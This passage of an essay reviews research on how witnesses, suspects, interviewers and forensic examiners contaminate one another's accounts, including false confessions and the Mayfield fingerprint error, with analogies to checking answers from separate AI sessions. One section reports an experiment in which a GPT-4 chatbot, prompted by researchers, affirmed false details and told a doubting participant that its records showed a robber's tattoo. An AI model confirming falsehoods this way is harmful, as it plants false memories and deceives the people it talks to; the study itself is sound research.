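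The statistic *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, with a slight correction for small samples. In the electrician experiment, the difference was 36 percentage points and the standard deviation about 30, so *g* was roughly 1.2 (1.17 after the correction). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.735 means that the average misled person does worse than about 77 per cent of the control group. With the same effect and a standard deviation of 20 points, the misled group would get about 55 per cent right if the control group got 70 per cent.

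The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average effect, and individual results vary widely. The meta-analysis gives their variance as 0.697, a standard deviation of 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. A particular set-up could therefore produce almost no effect or one well above 1. The paper suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related phenomena. The average is good evidence that later information damages people's reports, but it does not reliably predict how much damage one conversation will do.

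Researchers disagree about whether witnesses adopt more false details from talking to each other than from reading each other's accounts. In a 2004 experiment by Gabbert and colleagues, participants adopted more false details from a confederate who discussed the event with them than from a written account containing the same details. Bodner and colleagues found no such difference. A police officer who shows one witness another's statement may do as much harm as a conversation between the two would.

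### When witnesses correct each other

In most of these experiments, discussion could not have helped. In the study with the wallet, a partner who had not seen the theft had no way to check the claim, and in the study with the electrician, both partners were right about their own film. Jaeger and colleagues (2012) complain that research on conformity has concentrated on partners who are wrong on purpose. In their own recognition test, as Hope and Gabbert describe it, people followed reliable and unreliable sources equally often, but this did not harm their overall performance. They seem to have relied on the source mainly when they had little idea of the answer, and so had little accuracy to lose.

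Two witnesses who saw the same event can notice each other's mistakes. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second clip in which a car chases a man and a woman through the streets. Interviewers questioned each person three times, using a protocol modelled on the Dutch police's. The first and third interviews were individual. The second was individual for one third of the pairs and joint for the rest.

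Pairs made significantly fewer errors when their second interview was joint rather than separate. Pairs interviewed together left out 26 to 30 per cent of the errors they had made the first time, compared with 18 per cent for pairs interviewed separately. But they also left out 21 per cent of the correct details, compared with 11 per cent, so the errors fell partly because the pairs left out more details of every kind. Psychologists call this loss of correct details collaborative inhibition, and think it happens because one person's account disrupts how the other searches their memory.

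Interviewing the witnesses individually first made up for most of the loss. Over the first two interviews combined, pairs who stayed apart gave about 58 different correct details and 15 errors, while pairs who had a joint second interview gave 54 or 55 correct details and about 12 errors. Vredeveldt and van Koppen conclude that an individual interview followed by a joint one yields as much correct information as two individual interviews, with fewer errors.

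The evidence that discussion reduced errors overall is weaker than it looks. The combined total includes every error from the first interview, so discussion could reduce it only by preventing new ones. A calculation from the paper's averages suggests that most of the gap between the groups existed after the first interviews, before any witnesses had talked to each other. In the third interview, when everyone was alone again, the groups did not differ significantly in errors. The joint interview improved the account each pair gave together, but there is little evidence that it improved what each person reported afterwards.

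Two earlier experiments gave stronger results. *When discussion between eyewitnesses helps memory* (Vredeveldt, Groen and colleagues, 2017) used an eight-minute film with conversations, shoot-outs and fights, and a 2016 study used a violent scene from a play. In both, joint interviews reduced errors by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations, with no significant loss of correct details. The longer events may have given partners more to correct. The interviewers' follow-up questions may also have helped people remember details they would otherwise have lost in the conversation.

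In all these studies, pairs remembered more when they acknowledged, repeated and rephrased what the other had said and then added to it. In the car chase study, for example, one witness mentions the sound of the car, and the other agrees and adds that the engine was revving the whole time. Vredeveldt and van Koppen asked some pairs to talk in this way, but the instruction had no significant effect on how they talked or how much they remembered. Pairs who talked this way without being asked gave fuller accounts, but not more accurate ones.

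If two witnesses describe an attacker's jacket separately and agree, their agreement is evidence that they are right. If they settle on a description together, it may be better than either could have given alone, but police can no longer use one witness to check the other.

### Individual accounts first

Much of this conflict disappears if each witness gives a full account alone before any discussion. Hope and Gabbert describe a study in which teams of police firearms officers took part in a simulated incident. When officers conferred while writing their statements, almost half of the errors they exchanged ended up in another officer's statement. When officers first recalled the incident in detail alone, no errors passed into a colleague's final account.

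One possible reason for this benefit is that recalling an event strengthens the memory, so people notice when someone contradicts it. Gabbert and colleagues developed the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete at the scene or soon afterwards. People who completed it reported 42 per cent more correct details than people who were simply asked to describe what they saw, and they were better at resisting false details later. However, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich reported in 2009 that recalling an event made people more suggestible. In the fifty-year meta-analysis, a test soon after the event made no significant difference to the misinformation effect.

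The other reason is that a recorded first account shows what a witness said before hearing anyone else, so investigators can trace a detail that appears later. If one witness in the Lindh case had described a camouflage jacket in a first interview and the others had not, police would have known that the later descriptions came from one person. Witnesses often talk before the police arrive, though. In an Australian survey of students who had witnessed a crime alongside other people, 86 per cent had discussed it with another witness. Wright and colleagues advise officers to ask witnesses whether they have talked to each other, and not to treat the accounts of those who have as independent evidence.

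An overseer of AI models can use the same order, saving an answer from each isolated session before showing any session another's answer. Unlike the police, who can't return a witness's memory to its state before a conversation, the overseer can also discard a contaminated session and open a new one.

Separating witnesses can't make up for a poor view of the event. A witness who saw the attacker only from behind can't describe his face, and will give a less complete account alone than after talking to someone who saw it. Likewise, an AI session that receives only half of a spreadsheet can't report what is in the other half.

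Separation also cannot correct a mistake that several witnesses make for the same reason. Thorley recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Buckhout staged an assault on a professor in front of 141 students, with an innocent bystander nearby. Seven weeks later, 40 per cent of the students picked the attacker from six photographs, and 25 per cent picked the bystander, whose face was familiar from the scene. Two students chosen at random would both pick the attacker 16 per cent of the time and both pick the bystander about 6 per cent of the time. If two students agreed on one of these men, they would therefore be wrong more than a quarter of the time, even if they had never spoken to each other.

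## Whether questioning suspects separately exposes lies

Unlike honest witnesses, who can pass on mistakes unintentionally when they talk to each other, suspects who share a false alibi have agreed on it deliberately. Most people expect such suspects to contradict each other when questioned separately, as the elders did in the story of Susanna. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016), a review of 20 experiments, reports that both the public and professionals assume that inconsistency indicates deceit.

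An early experiment found the opposite, with lying pairs agreeing with each other more than truthful pairs did. In *Partners in crime*, Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) interviewed 10 pairs with a true alibi and 10 pairs with an invented one, questioning each person alone twice. Individual liars were also as consistent across the two interviews as truth tellers. Truth tellers more often added details in the second interview that they had left out of the first, which an investigator might easily mistake for a changing story.

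In *Deception among pairs*, Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003) asked 120 students to judge statements from 10 truthful and 10 lying pairs. The students most often justified their verdicts by how well the two partners agreed, but neither this nor any other cue was much use. Vernham and colleagues put the students' accuracy at between 52.5 and 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Students who saw more of the statements did no better than those who saw fewer.

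### Repeating a script and rebuilding a memory

Granhag and Strömwall had already suggested an explanation in 1999, the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. It holds that liars try to repeat what they have prepared, while truth tellers try to reconstruct what happened. A memory loses, gains and changes details each time someone recalls it, so an honest account varies. The hypothesis originally concerned one person's successive statements, but it applies equally to statements from two people. Two friends who really had lunch together may disagree about who suggested the restaurant because neither thought it worth remembering, whereas two liars who agreed on that detail beforehand will give the same answer.

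Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*, asked suspects what they had agreed on before their interviews. A researcher took 20 pairs of students to a shopping centre, pretended to receive a text message saying the study was running late, and left them in a restaurant for 45 minutes with £15 to spend on lunch. Another 20 pairs took two £5 notes from a purse and then had to claim they had been out for a similar lunch. Every pair had ten minutes alone together before separate interviews, and the researchers promised each person £10 if the interviewer believed them.

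Sixty-five per cent of the liars said they had prepared a joint strategy, compared with 30 per cent of the truth tellers. Most of the truth tellers who had not prepared thought it unnecessary. The truth tellers who did prepare mainly reminded each other of what had happened, while the liars worked on matching their stories. Of the 26 liars who prepared, eight had agreed on what to say they ate and drank, but only three on where they sat. Four had decided to be vague, which lowers the risk of contradiction but makes the account less detailed. After the interviews, the liars worried most about their answers on the restaurant's layout.

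Preparing together isn't in itself a sign of guilt. Sakrisvold's thesis *Come lie with me* (2022) notes that research on such strategies had mostly relied on self-reports. When Sakrisvold and colleagues observed honest and lying pairs talking before their interviews, the honest pairs were also concerned with establishing a story.

### Questions outside the prepared story

If liars agree because they have prepared the same answers, an interviewer can ask about something they have not prepared. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested this with the restaurant alibi in *Outsmarting the Liars*. According to a later overview by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues with the same main title, the interviewer began with expected questions, such as what the person did in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space ("where were the closest diners?") and time ("Who finished their food first, you or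 your friend?"), and asked the person to sketch the layout. Participants confirmed afterwards that the spatial questions and the drawing had surprised them.

On the expected questions, the overlap between partners' answers did not separate liars from truth tellers better than chance. On the spatial questions and the drawings, lying pairs matched less than truthful pairs. The best result was 80 per cent correct, but accuracy differed between the two groups. The law blog Bennett & Bennett (2009) reports the paper's rate for each group, shown in the first two columns below. The other columns show what share of "liar" verdicts would be right at those rates if half of all pairs were lying and if only one in ten were.

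| Basis of the verdict | Liars identified | Truth tellers identified | Precision if half lie | Precision if one in ten lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions | 80% | 60% | 67% | 18% |
| Drawings | 75% | 80% | 79% | 29% |

The spatial questions caught slightly more liars, but they also put 40 per cent of honest people under suspicion, twice as many as the drawings did. When lying is uncommon, most of the people either method flags are honest. The rates are also uncertain, because with 20 pairs of each kind, as in the study of strategies, a different result for one pair changes a rate by five percentage points.

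Drawings may work better because a liar can mention a bar or a window without saying where it was, but can't draw it without putting it somewhere. Vrij and colleagues also tried drawings on individual suspects, in an experiment where 31 "agents" collected a decoder from another person. The agents later described and sketched the place where this had happened, and 16 of them lied about the location. Twelve of the 15 truth tellers included the other person in the sketch, compared with two of the 16 liars. In the spoken descriptions, eight truth tellers and two liars mentioned the person. The liars had invented a place, and apparently most either forgot to put anyone in it or wanted to avoid questions about who it was.

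Unexpected questions work against a plan that suspects have agreed on for much the same reason that random questions do in the mathematical proof. But people who are telling the truth, unlike honest provers, can fail the test. The question has to concern something that people who were there would remember. If it is too obscure, honest partners will guess, and a liar can safely say "I can't remember". Vrij and colleagues argue that this answer arouses suspicion only when the question is about a central part of the event. Interviewers therefore need unexpected questions about central parts of the event, and there may not be many.

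People questioned about an opinion have no event to recall, so one study in the Gothenburg thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* compared their arguments for and against it. The 98 participants were in pairs who shared a strong opinion on a controversial topic. Partners prepared together. In separate interviews, each argued for the opinion they claimed to hold and then against it. Truthful pairs agreed with each other more when arguing for their claimed opinion than when arguing against it, while lying pairs agreed equally on both. Because this method compares each pair with itself, the interviewer doesn't need to know how much two honest people normally agree.

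### How well the findings have held up

By 2016, unexpected questions had a fair amount of support. The review by Vernham and colleagues lists further experiments in which such questions separated lying from truthful groups, with adults, with children, and with people describing plans rather than past events. Reported accuracy ranged from about 60 to 100 per cent. In one exception, a study by Mac Giolla and Granhag, truth tellers were more consistent than liars on both expected and unexpected questions. The evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and each of the review's three authors had led at least one of the 20 studies.

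Later research on alibi witnesses gives more reason for caution. In these experiments, a second person who is at least partly innocent, such as a friend who lies to help, supports the suspect's story. Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Partners under pressure*, found that lying pairs of this kind were considerably more consistent than truthful ones, as in the 2003 experiment. Both kinds of pair agreed less about details that were less likely to catch someone's attention at the time, but agreement fell considerably further among the truth tellers. An interviewer who asks about ever smaller details may therefore make honest people look worse.

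*Mapping deception in adolescents* found the reverse for prominent details. In that study, 150 teenagers in groups of three either experienced an event or imagined it, and later marked positions on a sketch in individual interviews. Vernham and colleagues report that truthful groups agreed significantly more than lying groups when only the prominent parts of the event were compared. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, a study of individual suspects, small details were no better than central ones at revealing contradictions between interviews. Liars in that study were less consistent than truth tellers, probably because the researchers had made it hard to repeat a script by asking focused questions, telling people to answer without delay, and not warning them about another interview.

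Results also depend on what researchers count as inconsistency. If one friend remembers the music in the restaurant and the other remembers a rude waiter, their accounts overlap very little but don't contradict each other. Most experiments on pairs measure overlap. Sakrisvold's thesis gave readers short written cases with each kind of inconsistency. Readers found contradictory statements less believable and thought the suspects more likely to be guilty, but they found statements with little overlap just as believable as consistent ones. Investigators may therefore ignore the differences in overlap that most experiments measure.

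This may partly explain why people detect lies less accurately than statistical classification does. The 80 per cent in the restaurant study came from a classification based on scored answers, so the interviewer did not have to decide during the conversation who was lying. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues in which interview methods designed to make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, led to 71 per cent correct classifications, compared with 56 per cent for standard interviews. The meta-analysis combined statistical classification with human judgement. When Levine and colleagues separated the two, statistical classification was right 78 per cent of the time and human judgement 62 per cent. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's own experiments, observers who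 read transcripts judged more accurately when the questions were unexpected, but the interviewers who asked those questions did no better than chance.

*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* also reported a null result. Some participants planned to install a virus on a network computer, and others planned to install a presentation program. A confederate of the researchers stopped each of them on the way and asked about their plans. Unexpected questions produced longer answers, but the liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible. Published successes may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* describes an analysis by Luke, which found that researchers studying cues to deception have great freedom in how they score answers, tend to leave out non-significant findings, and report more significant findings than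 studies of that size should produce.

The broadest test so far is *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 people. When members of a group were compared with each other, liars were less consistent on average (*g* = 0.39), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.242). This doesn't establish that liars and truth tellers were equally consistent, because the data were only 1.43 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For one person's repeated statements, the data were almost ten times as likely if liars and truth tellers were equally consistent as if they were not.

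An average near zero is roughly what one would expect if liars could use their script in some studies but not in others, though a few small experiments that disagree by chance would look similar. The evidence so far suggests that separating suspects helps when the questions go beyond their prepared story, and that neither consistency nor inconsistency is by itself a sign of lying. An investigator has to know what the suspects could have prepared and how much two honest people would agree on the same question.

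### Checking statements against evidence

The same meta-analyses found a much larger difference between liars and truth tellers when researchers compared statements with evidence instead of with each other (*g* = 1.38). If scores follow a bell curve, the average liar was less consistent with the evidence than about 92 per cent of truth tellers.

This comparison works best when interviewers don't reveal the evidence too early. In a method called the Strategic Use of Evidence, an interviewer who has footage of the suspect's car on Sunday afternoon first asks what the suspect did that day, then whether anyone drove the car, and only later mentions the footage. An innocent driver will probably say they took the car out, while a guilty one tends to avoid the subject or make a denial that the footage contradicts. Vrij and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which interviewers trained in the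 method judged 85.4 per cent of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for untrained interviewers.

The method also works with groups. In a 2014 experiment with groups of three, lying groups contradicted the evidence, themselves and each other more than truthful groups did. The liars could not plan around evidence they didn't know about. But the investigator needs something to check their statements against, just as the official in the bus example needs the spreadsheet.

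### Questioning suspects together

Investigators who interview suspects separately can't see how they remember an event together. For *Collective interviewing of suspects* (2012), researchers interviewed 21 truthful and 22 lying pairs about a restaurant lunch, with both partners present. Truthful partners interrupted and corrected each other more than liars did, and added more to each other's answers. Scientific American's *Group Interrogation Reveals Liars* reports that they interrupted four times as often. The liars had a simple story to tell and little reason to correct a partner who was telling it as agreed.

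Truthful partners can also draw on a shared memory of the event, which liars lack. People who go through an event together tend to remember different parts of it and to know who is likely to remember what, which psychologists call transactive memory. One partner can ask the other what the waiter said, or let the other tell a part they know better. In *Social Indicators of Deception*, Driskell and colleagues (2012) looked for such exchanges between police officers and firefighters who had worked as partners, some describing a real event and others an invented one. Vernham and colleagues count this among several studies in which truthful pairs interacted more than lying pairs.

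In a joint interview, each suspect hears the other's answers and can adapt to them. As with witnesses, investigators can avoid most of this by taking individual statements first. *Applying the verifiability approach to deception detection in alibi witness situations* (2020) used that order with suspects and their alibi witnesses. The verifiability approach means judging a statement by how many details an investigator could check, such as a card payment or a named third person. Observers who used this approach detected lies better when they had the joint statements.

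Joint interviews may help partly because suspects don't expect them. An Al Qaeda training manual found by Manchester police in 2000 contains instructions to rehearse answers to likely questions and to keep to the cover story even when shown evidence of involvement. Vernham and colleagues point out that these instructions were written on the assumption that suspects would be interviewed separately. A group that expected a joint interview could also rehearse interrupting one another.

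## How questioners and case information contaminate a judgement

Police who keep witnesses or suspects apart often send the same detective to question all of them. If the detective mentions the first person's account while questioning the second, the two accounts may agree even though the two people never met. This is called interviewer contamination, in which a questioner passes facts or expectations to the person questioned. Case information can also affect experts who have no memory of the crime. A fingerprint examiner, for example, may read a smudged print differently after learning what a colleague concluded.

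### Interviewers who expect an answer

In the 1980s, prosecutors charged staff of the McMartin Preschool in California with sexually abusing their pupils, based largely on interviews with the children. The trials ended in 1990 without a conviction. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) compares interviews from this case and a similar one with interviews from a child protection service, 54 in total. Suggestive techniques were much more common in the two daycare cases.

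Garven and colleagues (1998), in *More than suggestion*, tested the McMartin interview techniques on preschool children who had met a visitor to their classroom. One group of 30 children heard only suggestive questions about things the visitor had not done. Another 36 heard suggestive questions combined with those techniques, such as telling a child what other children had said and praising the answers the interviewer wanted. Children made 17 per cent of the possible false accusations in the first group and 58 per cent in the second. Neither group had a neutral interview, so even the lower figure includes the effect of suggestive wording.

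Garven, Wood and Malpass tested two of these techniques separately in a 2000 follow-up with 120 children aged five to seven. Praising children for the answers the interviewer wanted, and showing disappointment at other answers, raised the rate of false accusations against a visitor from 12 to 35 per cent. For fantastic events, such as a helicopter trip from school, the rate rose from 5 to 52 per cent. Telling children what others had said made little difference. The children repeated their accusations in a second interview without any praise, so even a neutral interviewer would have recorded a false account.

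An interviewer can also contaminate an account without such obvious techniques. In an experiment from the 1990s by Ceci, Leichtman and White, preschool children played a game, and a month later an interviewer asked them about it. The interviewer had a one-page note on what might have happened, some of it false, and could ask questions in whatever way seemed natural. The children recalled 93 per cent of events correctly where the note was right. Where it was wrong, 34 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds and 18 per cent of the five- and six-year-olds confirmed at least one event that had not happened.

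The obvious remedy is to use an interviewer who doesn't know the case, though that person may not know what to ask. Cantlon, Payne and Erbaugh (1996) studied real interviews about suspected child abuse and found that children disclosed abuse more often when the interviewer did not know the allegation. Nobody could establish which disclosures were true, so the study doesn't show that blind interviews are more accurate, but it suggests that they don't necessarily miss what a child has to tell.

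### A chatbot that confirms false details

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of feedback in adults, with a chatbot as the interviewer. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute film of an armed robbery and assigned 50 to each of four conditions. The control group had no interview. A second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth group got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on each answer.

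Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants reported as true.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey result is the ordinary misinformation effect. Having a scripted chatbot ask the same questions made no statistically significant difference. Commenting on the answers did increase false memories. The chatbot that commented produced significantly more of them than the scripted one, and the two differed mainly in those comments. A week later, the gap between the commenting chatbot's group and the control group had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group had got worse. The memory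 test may have contributed to that decline, as it asked everyone about the false details, including whether one of the robbers had a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also report that people who had talked to the commenting chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. That figure is hard to interpret because part of the difference comes from how many people in each group had any false memories. Every false memory scored between 1 and 3 for confidence, but the control group averaged 0.475, so the averages must include zeros for people who had none.

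A more serious limit is that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to mislead. They prompted it to describe the false answers as consistent with the evidence and to elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one. The experiment therefore measures how a chatbot set up to confirm falsehoods can affect a witness. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would confirm them. It also had no human interviewer for comparison, so it can't show whether one with the same script would do more damage.

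### Confessions with details from the police

Contamination is most dangerous when it is mistaken for corroboration. *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) reports that 40 of the first 250 people exonerated by DNA testing after conviction in the United States had falsely confessed. Leo and colleagues (2013) cite a count of 78 in 302. The two counts probably differ in what they treat as a confession, since otherwise 38 of the next 52 exonerees would have falsely confessed.

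Garrett had earlier examined the confessions of those 40 people in *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), using trial or pretrial records he obtained for 38 of them. Two had said little more than that they did it. According to the police, the other 36 had given specific and accurate details of the crime. In 27 of the 38 cases, detectives stressed that these details were not public or that other evidence corroborated them.

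Since all of these people were innocent, they could not have learned the details by committing the crime. Some may have guessed, or picked up facts already circulating, but Garrett thinks the police disclosed most of the information during interrogation. He does not claim they did it on purpose. A detective who is sure of a suspect's guilt may not notice how much he reveals in his questions.

Jeffrey Deskovic was a teenager when a classmate was raped and murdered. He was eager to help the police, who questioned him many times. During one session they turned a tape recorder on and off, recording 35 minutes in total. They said he had drawn an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that had never been made public, and had told them he hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle. Officers testified that they searched again the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap.

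DNA tests had excluded Deskovic before the trial. The district attorney suggested that the DNA might have come from a consensual partner of the victim, and assured the jury that detectives had not revealed any of their evidence to Deskovic or anyone else. The jury convicted him, and he spent more than 15 years in prison. In 2006 new tests matched the DNA to a man already convicted of another murder, who then confessed. Deskovic explained that he had told the police "what they wanted to hear". After a later inquiry, the district attorney's office thought that either the police had told Deskovic what he knew about the crime, deliberately or not, or their questioning at his school and elsewhere had spread the information. Garrett thinks it far more likely that the police told him.

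The jury's reasoning would have been sound if the police had not revealed the details. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of guilty suspects could supply a certain detail unprompted, but only 1 per cent of innocent ones could. Hearing a suspect supply it then multiplies the odds of guilt by 90. But if an interrogator has already mentioned the detail, almost any suspect who has agreed to confess can repeat it, so it has almost no value as evidence. The confession reads the same either way, and a court can learn only from a record of the questions whether the suspect was told the detail. In Garrett's study, 22 of the interrogations had been recorded, but none of them completely.

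Courts often took the details as a sign that a confession was reliable. Judges admitted every confession that defence lawyers challenged, and some refused relief even after DNA tests had excluded the prisoner. The people who confessed were also unusually open to suggestion, since 26 of the 40 were under 18, mentally disabled or both.

Garrett warns that these cases do not represent false confessions in general. To enter his study, a confession had to hold up through a conviction and usually several appeals, which a vague or obviously coerced one would have been less likely to do. We therefore can't use the 36 out of 38 to estimate how often false confessions contain inside information, but the cases do show that an innocent person's confession can contain a lot of it.

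### The fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations, and sent images of fingerprints from the bag to other countries for help. Eight days after the bombings, the FBI announced a match with Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents arrested him on 6 May, and he was held for two weeks before the FBI accepted that it might be wrong. The print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs how several experienced people made the same mistake.

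An FBI supervisor, Terry Green, first marked seven features on the Madrid print so that a computer could search the prints of more than 47 million people for similar ones. It returned 20 candidates from the criminal file, and Green decided that the fourth, Mayfield, was a match. According to the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Green did not yet know Mayfield's name. The laboratory learned only after identifying Mayfield that he was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute.

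The print itself mostly misled Green at this stage. Up to ten features in Mayfield's print corresponded in position to features in Daoud's, which is extraordinarily rare. A search of millions of prints is good at finding such coincidences because it selects the prints most like the original, whether or not the right person is in the database. One fingerprint examiner told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

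Comparing the two prints then changed what Green saw in the Madrid print. The Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* could show this because the computer search had preserved his first reading. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed the type or position of five of the seven features, and each change made the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. He had first marked one ridge as splitting in two, but now marked it as simply ending. Daoud's fingerprint later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five. Green also marked five new features that did not exist on Daoud's finger. By the end he had 15 points of similarity, where there had been at most ten. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because Green used Mayfield's print to decide what the Madrid print contained and then treated the resemblance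 as evidence.

### What the verifiers knew

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified this one knowing that a colleague had already declared a match. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, then looked over the result and agreed. Two other examiners saw the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither finished a comparison, and one of them could say only that he might have mentioned his concerns in passing.

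An international panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI convened that June concluded that knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners admitted that his great respect for Green and Massey had biased his own examination. He also said that he had not had to settle any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking charge in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. This could mean that the first examiners were nearly always right, or that the verifiers nearly always went along with them.

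The Inspector General was less sure than the panel, and found too little evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning, but he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him. A fourth expert, Kenneth Moses, also identified Mayfield in an independent examination that a judge had ordered. Mayfield's lawyers had chosen Moses from three names the FBI Laboratory recommended, and he was under no pressure to please the FBI.

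Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests. He was free of institutional pressure, but he knew what the FBI had concluded. In a later talk about his mistake, he recalled the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Of the people in this chain who endorsed the match, only Green had examined the print without knowing of an earlier verdict. It is impossible to say whether a blind verifier would have caught the error, because the similarity between the two men's prints could have misled that person too.

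The Spanish police, who had doubted the match since April, told the FBI on 19 May that the print was Daoud's. Green still thought it was Mayfield's. Wieners quickly agreed that it was Daoud's but did not trust his own objectivity. He asked Stephen Meagher, another unit chief, to take part because Meagher had not been involved in the original identification.

### Experts and their own earlier verdicts

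The Mayfield case doesn't show how much of the error came from knowing an earlier verdict and how much came from an unusually confusing print. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues, Charlton and Péron, tried to separate the two effects. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case about five years before. The experts didn't know this. They were told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, and were asked to disregard that and judge the prints for themselves. Three now said that the prints didn't match, a fourth said there wasn't enough information to decide, and one stood by the original verdict.

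With only five experts, four changes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The experiment also had no control group who saw their old prints again without the story, and examiners sometimes change their minds anyway. A much larger study by Ulery and colleagues in 2012 gives a rough baseline, in which examiners who saw the same prints again after some months repeated 89 per cent of their identifications. If each of Dror's experts had an 11 per cent chance of changing their decision, at least four of the five would do so in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The prints in the two studies may have differed in difficulty, but chance is a poor explanation for the result.

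It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary work. Hearing that a pair of prints is a famous mistake comes close to being told the answer, and most examiners never hear this. When Dror and Charlton used more routine information, such as a suspect's confession, experts changed far fewer of their decisions.

### Recording a judgement before learning more

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first examiner's conclusion, which removes one source of contamination. The FBI introduced the procedure after the Mayfield case and found that it took more than leaving the conclusion out of the file. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes the precautions. A supervisor picks a verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard talk about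 the case. The verifier gets an unmarked photograph of the print but no screen images from the computer search, because those images would reveal that the computer had suggested a match.

A request for a second opinion can reveal the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI requires ordinary verification only for identifications, so an examiner who gets a request for it knows that a colleague has found a match. For blind verification, the laboratory therefore mixes in some cases in which the first examiner excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion. The Inspector General had recommended using similar-looking prints that did not match as decoys, but the FBI found these too slow to prepare. The laboratory uses blind verification mainly in cases that rest on a single print, where it considers an error most likely.

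Blind verification does not prevent the kind of contamination that affected Green, who had no earlier verdict to go on. Linear sequential unmasking addresses it by controlling the order in which an examiner receives information. Forensic scientists proposed an early version for DNA in 2008, and Dror and colleagues extended it to other kinds of comparison in 2015. In a fingerprint case, it works roughly as follows. Someone other than the examiner first removes information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's confession. The examiner then studies only the crime-scene print, marks its features, and records how clear they are and whether the print is good enough to use. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two only after recording this. If the comparison reveals a new feature or changes the reading of an old one, the examiner may say so but must record the change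 separately and leave the first reading intact. Any other potentially relevant information comes later, in an order fixed beforehand, and the examiner records a judgement before and after each disclosure.

The FBI's rules now follow the first part of this sequence. Examiners must finish and document their analysis of the crime scene print before they see any known print, and they must record anything they notice later on a second photograph. Under such rules, Green would have had a record of his seven original features in front of him. He could still have changed five of them, but only openly. He told investigators that he never looked back at how he had first marked a print, so he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong.

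We have less evidence of how much these procedures change results than of why they should. All the FBI examiners whom the Inspector General's staff interviewed in 2011 recalled at least a few disagreements between examiner and verifier, which had been extremely unusual before. They also said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion from a blind package. But these are recollections, and the laboratory had changed its training, documentation and way of choosing verifiers at about the same time. The FBI also said it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004, but some errors may have gone undiscovered.

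A 2011 study of DNA evidence by Dror and Hampikian comes closer to a direct test. Analysts who knew about a gang rape case in Georgia had examined a mixed DNA sample and concluded that one suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian sent the same data, without the background, to 17 other analysts. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original result. Some of this variation must come from differences in judgement between analysts, since the 17 disagreed among themselves. But if the background had made no difference, we would expect more of them to have reached the original conclusion.

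A leading prompt contaminates a fresh AI session in the same way. If the official in the bus example asks a new session, "Shouldn't this be 24 per cent instead of 34?", a reply of 24 is little better evidence than a confession that repeats what the detective said.

### Information that examiners need

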